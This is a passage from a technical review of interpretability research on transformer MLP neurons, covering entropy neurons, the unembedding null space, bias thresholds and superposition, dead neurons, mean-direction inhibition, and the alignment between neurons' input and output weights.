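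The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the ratio of matches to neurons falls to about 40% of its original value. Over the full range studied, from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the same exponent would reduce the ratio to about a fifth of its starting value. Untrained networks produced hardly any matches and no trend with size, so having more candidates to choose from does not by itself explain the growth.

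These shares are not comparable with the 1.3% and 4.16% from the earlier work, because a mutual best match needs no minimum correlation. The trend does support Gurnee and colleagues' suspicion. Dravid and colleagues also found that the matched neurons respond more selectively in larger models, while the unmatched neurons, a growing majority, remain less selective. Their explanation is that a larger model can give more of its important features their own neurons, but the number of features that have to share neurons grows faster. For weight analysis, this suggests that larger models contain more neurons worth examining individually, spread among many more that are not.

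### Start-of-text neurons and duplicates

Gurnee and colleagues had little interest in the start-of-text neurons that make up most of the top of GPT2-medium's norm ranking. These neurons contribute nothing to how the model processes particular words, because they respond to the same token at the start of every text.

A neuron that activates only on the first token could still be useful. Attention heads often place nearly all their attention on the first token when they have nothing to copy. In the median head of GPT2-medium, the vector a head would copy from that token has a norm 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so a head attending to it outputs almost nothing. The first token also has an unusual stream vector. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that in GPT-2 models the entries of the stream consistently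 vary more at the first position than elsewhere. Neurons with large norms that activate only there may help build this vector. If so, they affect every later position through attention, although they are active only once per text. Ablating them as a group would test this.

Gurnee and colleagues also counted a surprisingly large number of start-of-text neurons, 105, and found several near-duplicates for some individual words. One possible explanation they considered is that weight decay encourages the model to spread a computation over several neurons. The arithmetic doesn't support this for neurons close to ReLU, because weight decay favours neither arrangement once the norms are balanced. For example, one neuron with norms 2 and 2 has a penalty of 8, the sum of its squared norms. Two neurons that point the same way, each with norms √2 and √2, together do the same job with a penalty of 4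 each, so the total is also 8.

Gurnee and colleagues compared weight vectors directly and found very few exact duplicates. They took this as support for two other explanations. The near-duplicates may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, or they may make different errors that partly cancel when the model adds their outputs. Either way, an important function can be divided among many neurons with unremarkable norms, and a ranking by norm would miss it.

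### How an entropy neuron works

In GPT2-medium, neuron 945 of the final layer (L23.945) has the 15th largest norm but the least varied effect on token scores. This is puzzling because only normalisation and the unembedding follow the final layer. A neuron there should matter only through the scores, but this one has almost no direct effect on them.

Gurnee and colleagues traced the puzzle to the final normalisation, which divides the stream vector by a measure of its length. The neuron's output lies mostly in directions that the unembedding maps nearly to zero, but it still makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks every other part of the stream. The token scores move closer together and the softmax gives a flatter distribution, much as it does when the sampling temperature is raised.

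Entropy measures how flat a probability distribution is. It is the sum of −p ln p over all tokens, measured in nats. It is zero when one token has probability 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore called L23.945 an entropy neuron.

Suppose a model has three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0, and its stream vector has length 10. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 10, at right angles to the stream and in a direction the unembedding ignores. The new length is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1. Normalisation therefore multiplies the part of the stream that the unembedding reads by 1/√2, and the scores fall to about 2.8, 1.4 and 0.

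| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.87 | 2.83 | 0.77 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ranking is unchanged, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.66 nats. If A is the correct token, the loss, which is −ln of its probability, rises from 0.14 to 0.26. If B is correct, the loss falls from 2.14 to 1.68, and if C is correct, it falls from 4.14 to 3.09. An entropy neuron therefore raises the loss a little when the model's first choice is right and lowers it by more when that choice is wrong. This reduces the average loss only if the model would otherwise be too confident.

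The example leaves out the learned bias of the final normalisation layer. The model adds that bias after the division, so its contribution to the scores does not shrink. In GPT-2, the scores therefore move towards a fixed set of values instead of towards zero, and the ranking can change slightly.

### Fixing the activation by hand

To test their explanation, Gurnee and colleagues set the activation of L23.945 to a series of fixed values. Larger values sharply increased the number that the final normalisation divides by and raised the entropy. The rank of the correct token hardly changed. The loss rose when the model had been underconfident and fell when it had been overconfident. The 20 random comparison neurons had no effect of this kind.

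They also found an opposing neuron, neuron 2882 in the previous layer, whose norm is large too. The cosine between the two neurons' output weights is −0.886, so they write in nearly opposite directions. Increasing neuron 2882's activation made the normalisation divide by less and lowered the entropy. A copy of GPT2-small had an even more strongly opposed pair.

In some cases, however, increasing the activation of L23.945 lowered the entropy, and Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the true mechanism might be more complicated. The geometry of the example suggests one possible reason. Let s be the length of the part of the stream that the unembedding reads, and z the amount already present along the ignored direction. The scores are proportional to 1/√(s² + z²), so a neuron that adds m to z flattens the distribution only if z + m is further from zero than z. If s is 10 and z is −10, adding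 10 cancels the existing amount, and the entropy falls from 0.66 back to 0.44.

The same formula explains the partner neuron, which writes the opposite vector and can sharpen the distribution only if the residual stream already contains some of the first neuron's direction. We therefore cannot tell from a neuron's weights alone whether it acts as an entropy neuron or as its opposite, because that depends on what the stream already contains.

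### Which directions the unembedding ignores

Fixing a neuron's activation at an artificial value shows what the neuron can do, but the activation may never reach that value on real text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied how these neurons behave naturally and where their output goes.

Stolfo and colleagues began with a singular value decomposition of W_U, which splits the residual stream's space into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value measuring how strongly the matrix amplifies it. GPT2-small has 768 directions, and the singular values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th. A map from 768 dimensions to 50,257 scores need not ignore any direction, so training must have produced this drop. They call the ignored directions the effective null space. The six entropy neurons they selected in GPT2-small write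 almost entirely into this space.

This led to a static measure called ρ, the share of an output weight's length that lies in the effective null space. If V₀ holds the k directions with the smallest singular values, then

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

Stolfo and colleagues used k = 12 for GPT2-small and k = 40 for LLaMA2-7B, where 40 is about 1% of the stream's width. A random output weight would have a ρ of about √(k/d), or 0.125 for GPT2-small and 0.10 for LLaMA2-7B, so a value near 1 is far above chance.

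A related measure, LogitVar, is the variance of the cosines between w_out and the vocabulary's token vectors. It is low when the neuron affects all tokens about equally. Both measures ignore the length of w_out, so an analyst can combine either one with a norm without counting length twice.

To test whether the effect comes through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average in two runs. In one, the final normalisation responded as usual, which gave the neuron's total effect on the loss. In the other, they held its divisor at the original value, which left only the direct effect. The two effects were about the same for 100 random neurons in GPT2-small, but for the six entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the total.

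In both GPT2-small and LLaMA2-7B, the effect of neurons with a high ρ depended most on normalisation. This is good evidence for the static measure, because ρ predicts the outcome of an experiment from the output weight and the unembedding alone.

The pattern also appeared, with varying strength, in GPT2-medium, Phi-2, Gemma-2B and two Pythia models. About 80% of the strongest entropy neurons' effect came through normalisation in GPT2-small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in the Pythia models and Gemma-2B. Part of the difference may come from dropout, which randomly zeroes values during training. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160m that were identical except that one was trained with dropout on the residual stream. That version had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so. Dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which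 leaves some directions unused. This explains how a null space can arise, but entropy neurons may still form in models trained without dropout.

### Entropy neurons on ordinary text

Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT2-small at its average. The loss fell slightly where the model's prediction was right and rose where the model was confidently wrong, which is the pattern in the three-token example. They describe it as hedging, and also found it in the strongest entropy neuron of LLaMA2-7B.

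The clearest case came from repeated text, where the model can predict the second copy with great confidence because its induction heads find the first copy and continue it. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of text and capped entropy neurons during the repeat. Capping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%. When they also diverted three induction heads to the first token, which effectively switches them off, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level on the first copy. So the neuron responds to the induction heads and limits the confidence they create.

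Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested the link with copying by giving models false statements. In one prompt, they stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese and then began the same sentence again. Phi-1.5 completed it with "English", but switched to "Japanese" after they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages.

Such changes were rare. When Phi-1.5's original answer came from neither the prompt nor its training, ablating entropy neurons made it copy the prompt in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. When the original answer came from training, the figures were 0.4% and 0.2%. Overall, ablating entropy neurons changed more answers than about 99% of random sets did in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but the figure was 91% in Mistral-7B and between 92% and 93% in Pythia-1.4B. Entropy neurons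 seem to suppress copying, as the work on repeated text implies, but they rarely determine the answer in these tests.

### Removing the normalisation

Baroni and colleagues ran a more drastic test by removing the step the mechanism depends on. They replaced the changing divisor in every normalisation layer of GPT-2 with a fixed number, one layer at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went. The entropy neurons in the resulting models were inactive, as the explanation predicts.

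This hurt the models' performance only slightly. On filtered text, GPT2-small's loss rose from 2.79 to 2.88, and the largest GPT-2 model's loss rose even less. Entropy neurons are therefore either only modestly useful or easy to replace during fine-tuning. If they are only modestly useful, that counts against the weight-decay argument, because these neurons have unusually large norms in GPT-2.

The average may not reflect rare but serious errors. On unfiltered text, the largest model without normalisation had a mean loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original, although the median losses were close. A very small number of sequences caused the difference, and Baroni and colleagues suggest that the model was extremely overconfident on them. Losing a hedging mechanism could explain this overconfidence. But the entropy neurons may have contributed little to it, because the smaller models had no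 such failures, and without the division nothing limits the length of the stream or the size of the scores.

The experiments with normalisation also show a weakness in reading a component's effect directly from the unembedding. That method treats the divisor in the final normalisation as fixed. For the attention heads of GPT2-small, Baroni and colleagues found that its estimates differed from the true direct effect on the correct token's score by about 49% of the average effect size. Entropy neurons are an extreme case because they act mostly through that divisor.

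### When norm is the wrong filter

Researchers first noticed entropy neurons by their large norms, and some later work made a large norm part of the definition. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected them by taking the 25% of last-layer neurons with the largest norms, then the ten of those with the lowest LogitVar. The neurons selected were largely the same in base models and in versions further trained to follow instructions or chat, with similar norms and LogitVar values. Entropy neurons therefore probably don't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence.

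Filtering by norm can exclude entropy neurons. Tighidet and colleagues selected these neurons using only low LogitVar and high ρ, then checked their norms. The selected neurons had larger norms than the rest of the layer in GPT-2, as expected, but smaller norms in Llama-3-8B. A search that started with the largest norms would have missed them in Llama-3-8B, so outside GPT-2 it is safer to select by ρ and LogitVar first and check the norm afterwards.

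## Biases and firing thresholds

Norms describe how strongly a neuron can act, but not how often. In an ungated neuron, the input bias b affects frequency most directly. The pre-activation is positive only when w_in · x exceeds −b, so a more negative bias means a higher threshold.

A simple model turns the threshold into a frequency. Suppose the normalised stream vectors, which have length √d, pointed in all directions equally often. Their cosine with w_in would have a standard deviation of 1/√d, so w_in · x would have a standard deviation of ‖w_in‖. The ratio b/‖w_in‖ then gives the threshold in standard deviations:

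| b / ‖w_in‖ | Share of tokens with a positive pre-activation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 16% |
| −2 | 2.3% |
| −3 | 0.13% |
| −4 | 0.003% |

The ratio should use the folded bias and weights. Real stream vectors heavily favour some directions, so these frequencies are only a reference point and are badly wrong for many neurons.

### Filtering out interference

Negative biases can counteract the interference caused by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A neuron that reads one feature's direction also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this interference in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list.

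These networks use the same vector W_i to store feature i and to read it back. When only feature i is present, with strength 1, the network returns ReLU(W_i · W_i + b_i) for it, which should be 1. For every other feature j it returns ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j), which should be 0. If the interference W_j · W_i is negative, it adds no error, because ReLU removes it. A negative bias b_j also removes small positive interference by pushing it below zero.

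The bias also weakens the response to the feature itself, so the vectors must be longer to compensate. For example, if two features have vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.3, a squared norm of 1 and no bias give an output of 1 for the present feature and 0.3 for the absent one. A squared norm of 1.43 and a bias of −0.43 give 1 and 0. Large norms together with negative biases are therefore a possible sign of superposition.

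Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, worked this out for n features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, only one of which is ever present. If the vectors have norm α, exact reconstruction requires

α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

The more features the circle holds, the longer the vectors and the more negative the biases:

| Features in two dimensions | Norm | Bias | Bias ÷ norm | Bias × norm |
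|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.37 | −0.54 |
| 6 | 1.41 | −1.00 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| 8 | 1.85 | −2.41 | −1.31 | −4.46 |
| 12 | 2.73 | −6.46 | −2.37 | −17.7 |

A bias near zero is not evidence against superposition. Four features in two dimensions are in superposition but need no bias, because each is at right angles to two of the others and opposite the third, which leaves no positive interference to filter out. The trained toy networks used this arrangement when there were five features, each absent 80% of the time, storing four as two opposite pairs and dropping the fifth. When the features were absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as a pentagon, where neighbours interfere positively and a negative bias becomes useful.

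### The pattern in Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for this sign in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They multiplied each neuron's input norm by its bias and compared the layers. The early layers clearly differed from the rest, with large norms and strongly negative biases. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. They plot the distributions but give no summary statistics, so the size of the difference is hard to state. They also found independent support in the activations, where neurons in the early layers responded to many unrelated phrases.

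The product is an awkward choice of measure, because rescaling a neuron changes it even when the neuron's function stays the same or nearly so. The ratio b/‖w_in‖ avoids the problem and moves in the same direction as the product in the circle example, so it would make a better test. (The formula printed in the 2023 derivation for the product is in fact the formula for the bias alone. Both fall as n grows, so the argument survives.)

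Early layers may also have negative biases because much of what they do is join tokens into words and phrases. A neuron that detects "social security" could receive one unit of input when the previous token is "social" and another when the current token is "security", and compute ReLU(x + y − 1). The bias of −1 keeps the neuron at zero unless both words are present, and it would be needed even if the two directions were perpendicular and so had no overlap.

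It is also unclear which kind of superposition a large norm with a negative bias would indicate. The circle example has the same number of neurons and features, so it models a residual stream that holds more features than it has dimensions, not neurons that each respond to several features. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the two probably occur together. Their later work on universal neurons makes that less certain, because those neurons also tend to have large norms and strongly negative biases, and many of them seem to detect a single feature. It is safer to conclude only that a neuron with a large norm and a negative bias is selective, whether it responds to one feature or several.

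### A proof that a neuron never activates

A bias can be so negative that no text could ever activate the neuron, and the weights alone are enough to prove it because normalised vectors have a limited length. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) explains that after LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a vector with d entries, the squared entries sum to d times their variance, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves a vector of length exactly √d. In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) includes this constant and finds that the length is then at most √d.

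A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. With folded weights and a normalised vector n, therefore,

w_in · n + b ≤ ‖w_in‖√d + b

If b is at or below −‖w_in‖√d, the right-hand side is at most zero, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every possible text and can be deleted without changing the model's output. If b is at least ‖w_in‖√d, the pre-activation is never negative, so ReLU passes it through unchanged and the neuron is a linear function of n. For a GELU neuron, a bias 3 below −‖w_in‖√d keeps the activation within 0.004 of zero.

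Researchers have used this kind of reasoning to shrink smaller networks. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) considers ReLU networks whose inputs come from a bounded region, and *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) removes or merges units that are always inactive or always active on the allowed inputs. A transformer's stream vectors are not bounded in this way, but normalisation bounds the input to every MLP layer.

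The limit is far too strict to be very useful. In GPT2-medium, √d is 32, so the bias would have to be 32 times the norm of w_in. If stream vectors pointed in random directions, a bias of about 5.3 times the norm would be enough to make the neuron activate only once in 20 million tokens on average. The limit is so strict because the proof has to cover a stream vector that points exactly along w_in, though nothing like that may ever occur.

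Measured weights are far from the limit. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, a preprint by Olli Tuomi, gives medians for Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters and a stream width of 2,560. These medians imply a typical input norm of roughly 2, so the proof would need a bias of about −100, whereas the typical bias is about −0.02. The estimate ignores folding, but no plausible correction would close a gap of several thousandfold.

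### Neurons that looked dead

Activation data give a very different estimate of how many neurons stay silent. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. It counts a neuron as dead if it never activated across a dataset of more than 20 million tokens, drawn from encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, court opinions, Reddit comments and other text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. Larger models had more dead neurons. These were concentrated in the first half of each model, where the remaining neurons also activated rarely.

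The largest OPT model has a stream width of 9,216, so the static proof would require biases 96 times the input norms. 70% of a layer is very unlikely to meet that condition. Most of these neurons are probably silent because real text never produces the stream vectors that would activate them, and a single neuron's weights contain no information about which vectors real text produces.

A neuron that never activates on a sample may also still activate on other text. A neuron that activates on average once in 20 million tokens has about a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of that size, but it would activate about 9,000 times in the 180 billion tokens Meta used to train OPT. Voita and colleagues therefore leave open whether their dead neurons are completely dead or respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample. They also found neurons that activate only at the first few positions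 of a text, which would have seemed dead if the sample had not included the beginnings of texts.

An exact answer is possible in at least one case. In Pythia models, the first MLP layer reads the stream before any attention layer has added to it, so its neurons depend only on the current token, as Gurnee and colleagues note. An analyst can normalise each vector in the embedding table and compute every neuron's pre-activation for the whole vocabulary. If a neuron's pre-activation is negative for every token, it will be negative in any text. This calculation uses only parameters, and it checks the inputs that can actually occur instead of relying on the bound √d. From the second layer on, there are far too many possible inputs to check.

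### Thresholds in models without biases

All of this assumes that the threshold is in the bias, but many current models have no such bias. In Llama-style models, neither the reading vectors of the gated neurons nor the RMSNorm layers supply one. Without a bias, the proof above can never succeed, because reversing a stream vector reverses the sign of the pre-activation, so half of all conceivable inputs make it positive.

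Yet neurons in these models do have thresholds, because a weight on a constant input works exactly like a bias. If the first coordinate of x were always 5, a weight of −0.2 on that coordinate would lower every pre-activation by 1. The stream has no coordinate reserved for this purpose, but its vectors share a large common component. Averaging the normalised stream at one layer over a corpus gives a vector m, the mean direction. Any stream vector is then m plus a deviation whose average is zero, and the average pre-activation is

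resting pre-activation = w · m + b

Here w is w_in in an ungated neuron and w_gate in a gated one. The equation is true of any model by definition. What is informative is how large the two terms are in practice. Tuomi measured them in Phi-2, where neurons do have biases, using 19 documents:

| Layer of Phi-2 | Median w · m | Median b | Median resting pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.535 | −0.027 | −1.568 |
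| 10 | −1.226 | −0.022 | −1.250 |
| 14 | −1.091 | −0.021 | −1.115 |
| 22 | −1.130 | −0.018 | −1.149 |

(The columns do not add up exactly because the median of a sum differs from the sum of the medians.)

In these layers, w · m is typically 48–56 times the size of b, and it is larger than b for more than 99.9% of neurons. In an untrained copy of the model, w · m is positive about as often as negative, so training made it negative for nearly all neurons. With a bias of −0.02 and a norm of about 2, the simple model at the start predicts that a neuron will have a positive pre-activation on almost half of all tokens, but the measured median in Phi-2 is 7.6%.

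This effect comes from a slight alignment between a neuron's reading vector and m. The median cosine has a magnitude of 0.07–0.12, compared with about 0.013 for random weights. But m has a length of about 7 to 10, so a neuron with an input norm of 2 and a cosine of −0.09 has a resting level of about −1.3. Only about 1% of the squared length of w sets the threshold, and the rest can respond to content.

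The contrast between the stream and the bias depends partly on where the LayerNorm bias β is counted. Tuomi used raw biases and included β in m, whereas folding moves w · β into the effective bias. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models he examined, β adds 7–26% to the inhibition that comes from the stream. The folded bias therefore matters more than the raw one, but still much less than the stream.

In the four middle layers of Pythia-410M that Tuomi followed through training, the biases start at zero and their typical size never exceeds about 0.04. The typical size of w · m, by contrast, had reached 0.84–0.95 by step 4,000. The bias in these layers therefore never had an important role to lose. This is compatible with the 2023 survey of Pythia, which found strongly negative biases in earlier layers.

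### What happens when the mean direction is removed

Tuomi tested whether the mean direction makes neurons fire less by removing the stream's component along it just before a layer of Phi-2, at all but the first 16 positions of each text. At layer 10, the share of activations above 0.5 rose ninefold, from about 1% to nearly 10%. Halving the component raised the share by less, and doubling it lowered the share. Across the three layers tested, full removal had 23–59 times the effect of subtracting equally large amounts along a random direction. It also changed the model's predictions far more than the random subtraction did.

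One objection is that removing any large component shortens the stream vector, so normalisation magnifies everything else. Tuomi addressed this by redirecting the component instead of deleting it. When he moved it to a random direction, which kept the vector's length about the same, strong activations rose almost as much as after deletion. When he moved it to the mean direction of layer 18, which has a cosine of 0.94 with that of layer 10, they hardly rose. The effect therefore depends on the component's direction, although he tested this at only one layer of one model.

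The preprint also reports a rank correlation of about 0.95 between resting pre-activation and activation frequency across the neurons of a layer, but Tuomi warns that this is close to a tautology. The resting level is the average of a neuron's pre-activations, and the frequency is the share of them above zero, so the two rank neurons similarly whenever the neurons' pre-activations have similar spreads. When he shuffled the resting levels among neurons and shifted each neuron's pre-activations to match, the correlation was still 0.87–0.93. In an untrained model given the same shifts, it was 0.98.

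A more informative control replaced m with a random vector of the same length. The median correlation over 50 draws fell to between 0.06 and 0.09, and no draw exceeded 0.23. The ordering therefore depends on the particular direction of m.

The input norm, a purely static measure, predicts activation frequency almost as well as the resting level does. Its rank correlation with frequency is about −0.89, so neurons with long input weights activate less often. Scaling cannot explain this, because when the bias is close to zero, multiplying w_in by a positive number does not change the sign of any pre-activation. Training must have produced longer input weights in the neurons that activate rarely. The norm is therefore a useful first guess at frequency in Phi-2, but the untrained copy shows no such relation, and Tuomi does not report it for any other model.

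### Other models, and the OPT exception

The negative resting levels recur in models with and without biases:

| Model | Median resting pre-activation, range over four layers | Size of w · m relative to b |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | −1.52 to −0.99 | 15–18 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | −1.08 to −0.74 | 38–43 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.14 to −0.37 | no bias |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.21 to −0.07 | no bias |

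The strength varies a great deal and is modest in TinyLlama. Tuomi repeated the removal experiment at one layer each in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The share of positive pre-activations rose by 32 percentage points in Pythia and 30 in Qwen, while the random control had almost no effect. Qwen is the clearest case because its gates have no bias that could also lower the pre-activations. Only Phi-2 has a random-direction control for the correlation.

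Of the eight further models in which Tuomi computed resting levels, the two OPT models were the exceptions. The average of their streams inhibits neurons about as strongly as GPT-2's does, but the LayerNorm bias excites them by nearly the same amount. Each contribution is 0.5–0.6 in size, and together they leave a typical w · m of about 0.006. Folding would add the LayerNorm bias's excitation to the effective bias but not the stream's matching inhibition, so OPT neurons would seem strongly inclined to activate to anyone reading the weights alone.

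The evidence for this exception is thin. One of the two models is the 350-million-parameter OPT, which Voita and colleagues describe as unlike the other OPT models. It applies LayerNorm after its attention and MLP layers instead of before them, and it has no dead neurons. The other OPT models do have dead neurons, and a neuron that never activates must have a negative average pre-activation. So resting levels near zero can be typical of an OPT layer only if its dead neurons are a minority. That may well be true of the 1.3-billion-parameter model Tuomi used, but in some layers of the largest OPT model, most neurons are dead. All the ReLU models he sampled are also OPT models, so the cause could be ReLU or something else about the family.

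### How much of the threshold is in the weights

Since the mean direction is an average over text, a neuron's threshold is only partly a static quantity. Some of the mean direction does come from parameters. The LayerNorm bias and the output biases of all earlier attention and MLP layers are the same at every token, and Tuomi calculated their share:

| Model | Share of the mean direction from fixed parameters |
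|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 52–84% |
| Phi-2 | 41–47% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26–40% |
| GPT-2-medium | 10–32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TinyLlama-1.1B, SmolLM2 | 0% |

Calculating even these shares requires some text. The model adds the output biases to the stream before normalisation, which divides them by a number that varies with the input. The average token embedding can't supply the part of the mean direction that the biases leave out, because it contributes almost nothing in Phi-2. That part is the average of what the attention and MLP layers compute from the text, and in the three models with no output biases, it is the entire mean direction.

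Little text is required. All neurons in a layer share a single vector m, and Tuomi's separate estimates of it from two halves of his documents had a cosine of 0.94–0.99. The kind of text matters more. The mean direction for prose has a cosine of 0.97–0.98 with the mean direction for other prose, but only 0.76–0.84 with the one for code. A resting level measured on prose may therefore be wrong for the same neuron when the model processes code.

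Tuomi's most extreme input was a single repeated token. It increased the number that normalisation divides by by a factor of 8–15, which almost erased the mean direction. At layer 24 of Phi-2, the component along that direction fell from 7.1 to 1.0, and the share of positive pre-activations rose from 9% to 79%. On ordinary text, the calculated resting levels had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured average pre-activations, which is unsurprising because both are averages of the same kind. On the repeated token, the correlation fell to 0.16, even though the weights and biases were the same.

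Ordinary text is unlikely to cause this failure. Repeating a block of four tokens instead of one returned the divisor to its usual value, and when normal text followed the repeated token, most of the inhibition returned within two or three tokens. Code is a bigger concern in practice, and it is better to compute the mean direction from code when studying how neurons respond to it.

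## Alignment between input and output weights in ungated neurons

A neuron's bias and its alignment with the mean direction largely determine how often it activates. The cosine between its input and output weights describes what the neuron does to the direction it reads. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, this cosine is related to how often the neuron activates, and the reason is still unclear.

### What the cosine measures

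Let u be the unit vector that points along w_in. If the normalised stream moves a small distance ε along u, the pre-activation rises by ε‖w_in‖. The activation changes by σ′(z) × ε‖w_in‖, where σ′(z) is the slope of the nonlinearity at the current pre-activation z. The neuron's output changes by that amount times w_out, and the part of w_out that lies along u is ‖w_out‖ cos(w_in, w_out). Per unit of distance moved, this gives

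response along w_in = σ′(z) × ‖w_in‖ × ‖w_out‖ × cos(w_in, w_out)

The two norms are never negative, so the cosine sets the sign whenever the slope is positive. ReLU has a slope of 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. GELU has a slope of 0.5 at z = 0 and 1.08 at z = 1. Its slope is slightly negative below about z = −0.75, though never less than −0.13, so a nearly inactive neuron can respond weakly with the opposite sign to its cosine. Oh and colleagues found that in the ungated models they trained, the average slope over a set of tokens was positive for nearly every neuron, which is why the weights alone gave the right sign there.

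The table compares three ReLU neurons that all have w_in = (1, 0) and b = −1 but differ in w_out. For the inputs (2, 1) and (2.1, 1), it shows the sum of the input and each neuron's output, ignoring normalisation.

| w_out | Cosine | Output at (2, 1) | Output at (2.1, 1) | Difference in first coordinate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.55, 0) | 0.15 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −1 | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.55, 0) | 0.05 |
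| (0, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.55) | 0.10 |

The neuron with a positive cosine strengthens the difference it detected, and the one with a negative cosine (an opposed neuron) weakens it. The third neuron doesn't change the first coordinate and copies the difference into the second. A cosine of zero means only that the neuron writes something other than what it reads. The stream may already contain what the neuron writes, or it may contain the opposite, which the neuron then deletes without having detected it.

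Oh and colleagues point out that the sum of these responses over all neurons is the trace of the layer's Jacobian, which is positive if the layer on balance amplifies small differences in the stream and negative if it shrinks them. Shuffling the output weights among the neurons changes this sum but leaves every norm the same.

### Response is not the amount written

The response describes how the output changes with the input, not how much the neuron writes in total. With its bias of −1, the opposed neuron in the table lowers the first coordinate from 2 to 1.5. With a bias of −1.9 it would lower it only to 1.95, and with a bias of 3 it would lower it to −0.5. The response is −0.5 in all three cases, and the other terms in the formula also stay the same.

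Exact erasure therefore depends on the bias and the weight norms as well as the cosine. If the bias is zero and the cosine is −1, a ReLU neuron removes a fixed fraction of any positive value along w_in, equal to the product of the norms of w_in and w_out. A product of 0.5 removes half the value, a product of 1 removes all of it, and a product of 2 reverses its sign.

In a real model the fraction removed is usually smaller, because the neuron reads the normalised stream but writes to the unnormalised one. If normalisation divides the stream by 10, a neuron with a norm product of 1 removes only a tenth of the component it reads. Substantial erasure then requires either very large norms or many neurons acting on the same directions.

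### The deletion hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that neurons with very negative cosines might delete information, but their only evidence was the cosines. Such weights make deletion possible, but whether it happens depends on how often the neuron is active, how large the residual stream's component along its input weight is, and what the rest of the layer writes in that direction.

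Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, found the same pattern while looking for neurons that pass information to one another. He compared every output weight with every input weight in GPT2-medium and GPT-J, expecting each layer's outputs to match the inputs of the next few layers. For most layers, the closest matches were within the same layer, and many neurons had output weights that matched or opposed their own input weights. He called neurons with opposed weights "erase" neurons and those with matching weights "preserve" neurons.

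His explanation of the erase neurons resembles the 2021 suggestion that space in the residual stream is scarce. Preserve neurons would do the opposite. Features overlap in superposition, so writing one disturbs others, and a preserve neuron could boost an important feature so that it survives the noise.

Kearney then checked a few neurons of each kind on the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English texts. He took them from layer 1 of GPT-2, where they seemed most common. Adding an erase neuron's output brought the stream's values along its input weight closer together and closer to zero. The new values were also much less correlated with the original ones. Adding a preserve neuron's output spread the values further apart, often into two clusters, as one would expect of a feature that is either present or absent.

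Some of this follows from the weights, since an active opposed neuron must shrink differences along its input weight unless it overshoots. The test also shows that one neuron can shrink them enough to matter.

Kearney also removed each erase neuron and measured what the rest of the layer wrote along the same direction. That output correlated with the original values substantially more than the full layer's output did. He concludes that a single neuron does much of the erasing. But the result also suggests that the other neurons were adding to the direction where it was already strong, and that the erase neuron was partly cancelling their output, which is different from removing what earlier layers wrote. He did not test the central claim of the deletion hypothesis, that later layers no longer need the information.

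### Neurons that are active on most tokens

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the cosine between each neuron's input and output weights against its activation frequency in GPT2-small, GPT2-medium and Pythia-160m. Almost all neurons that activated very often had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network, and they were not universal. Gurnee and colleagues had not expected such a strong relation and listed it among the results they did not fully understand. Oh and colleagues still described it as unexplained in 2026.

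At the other end of the range, universal neurons activate rarely and tend to have high cosines for their layer. So the relation is probably not limited to a few extreme neurons, although Gurnee and colleagues report no correlation coefficient.

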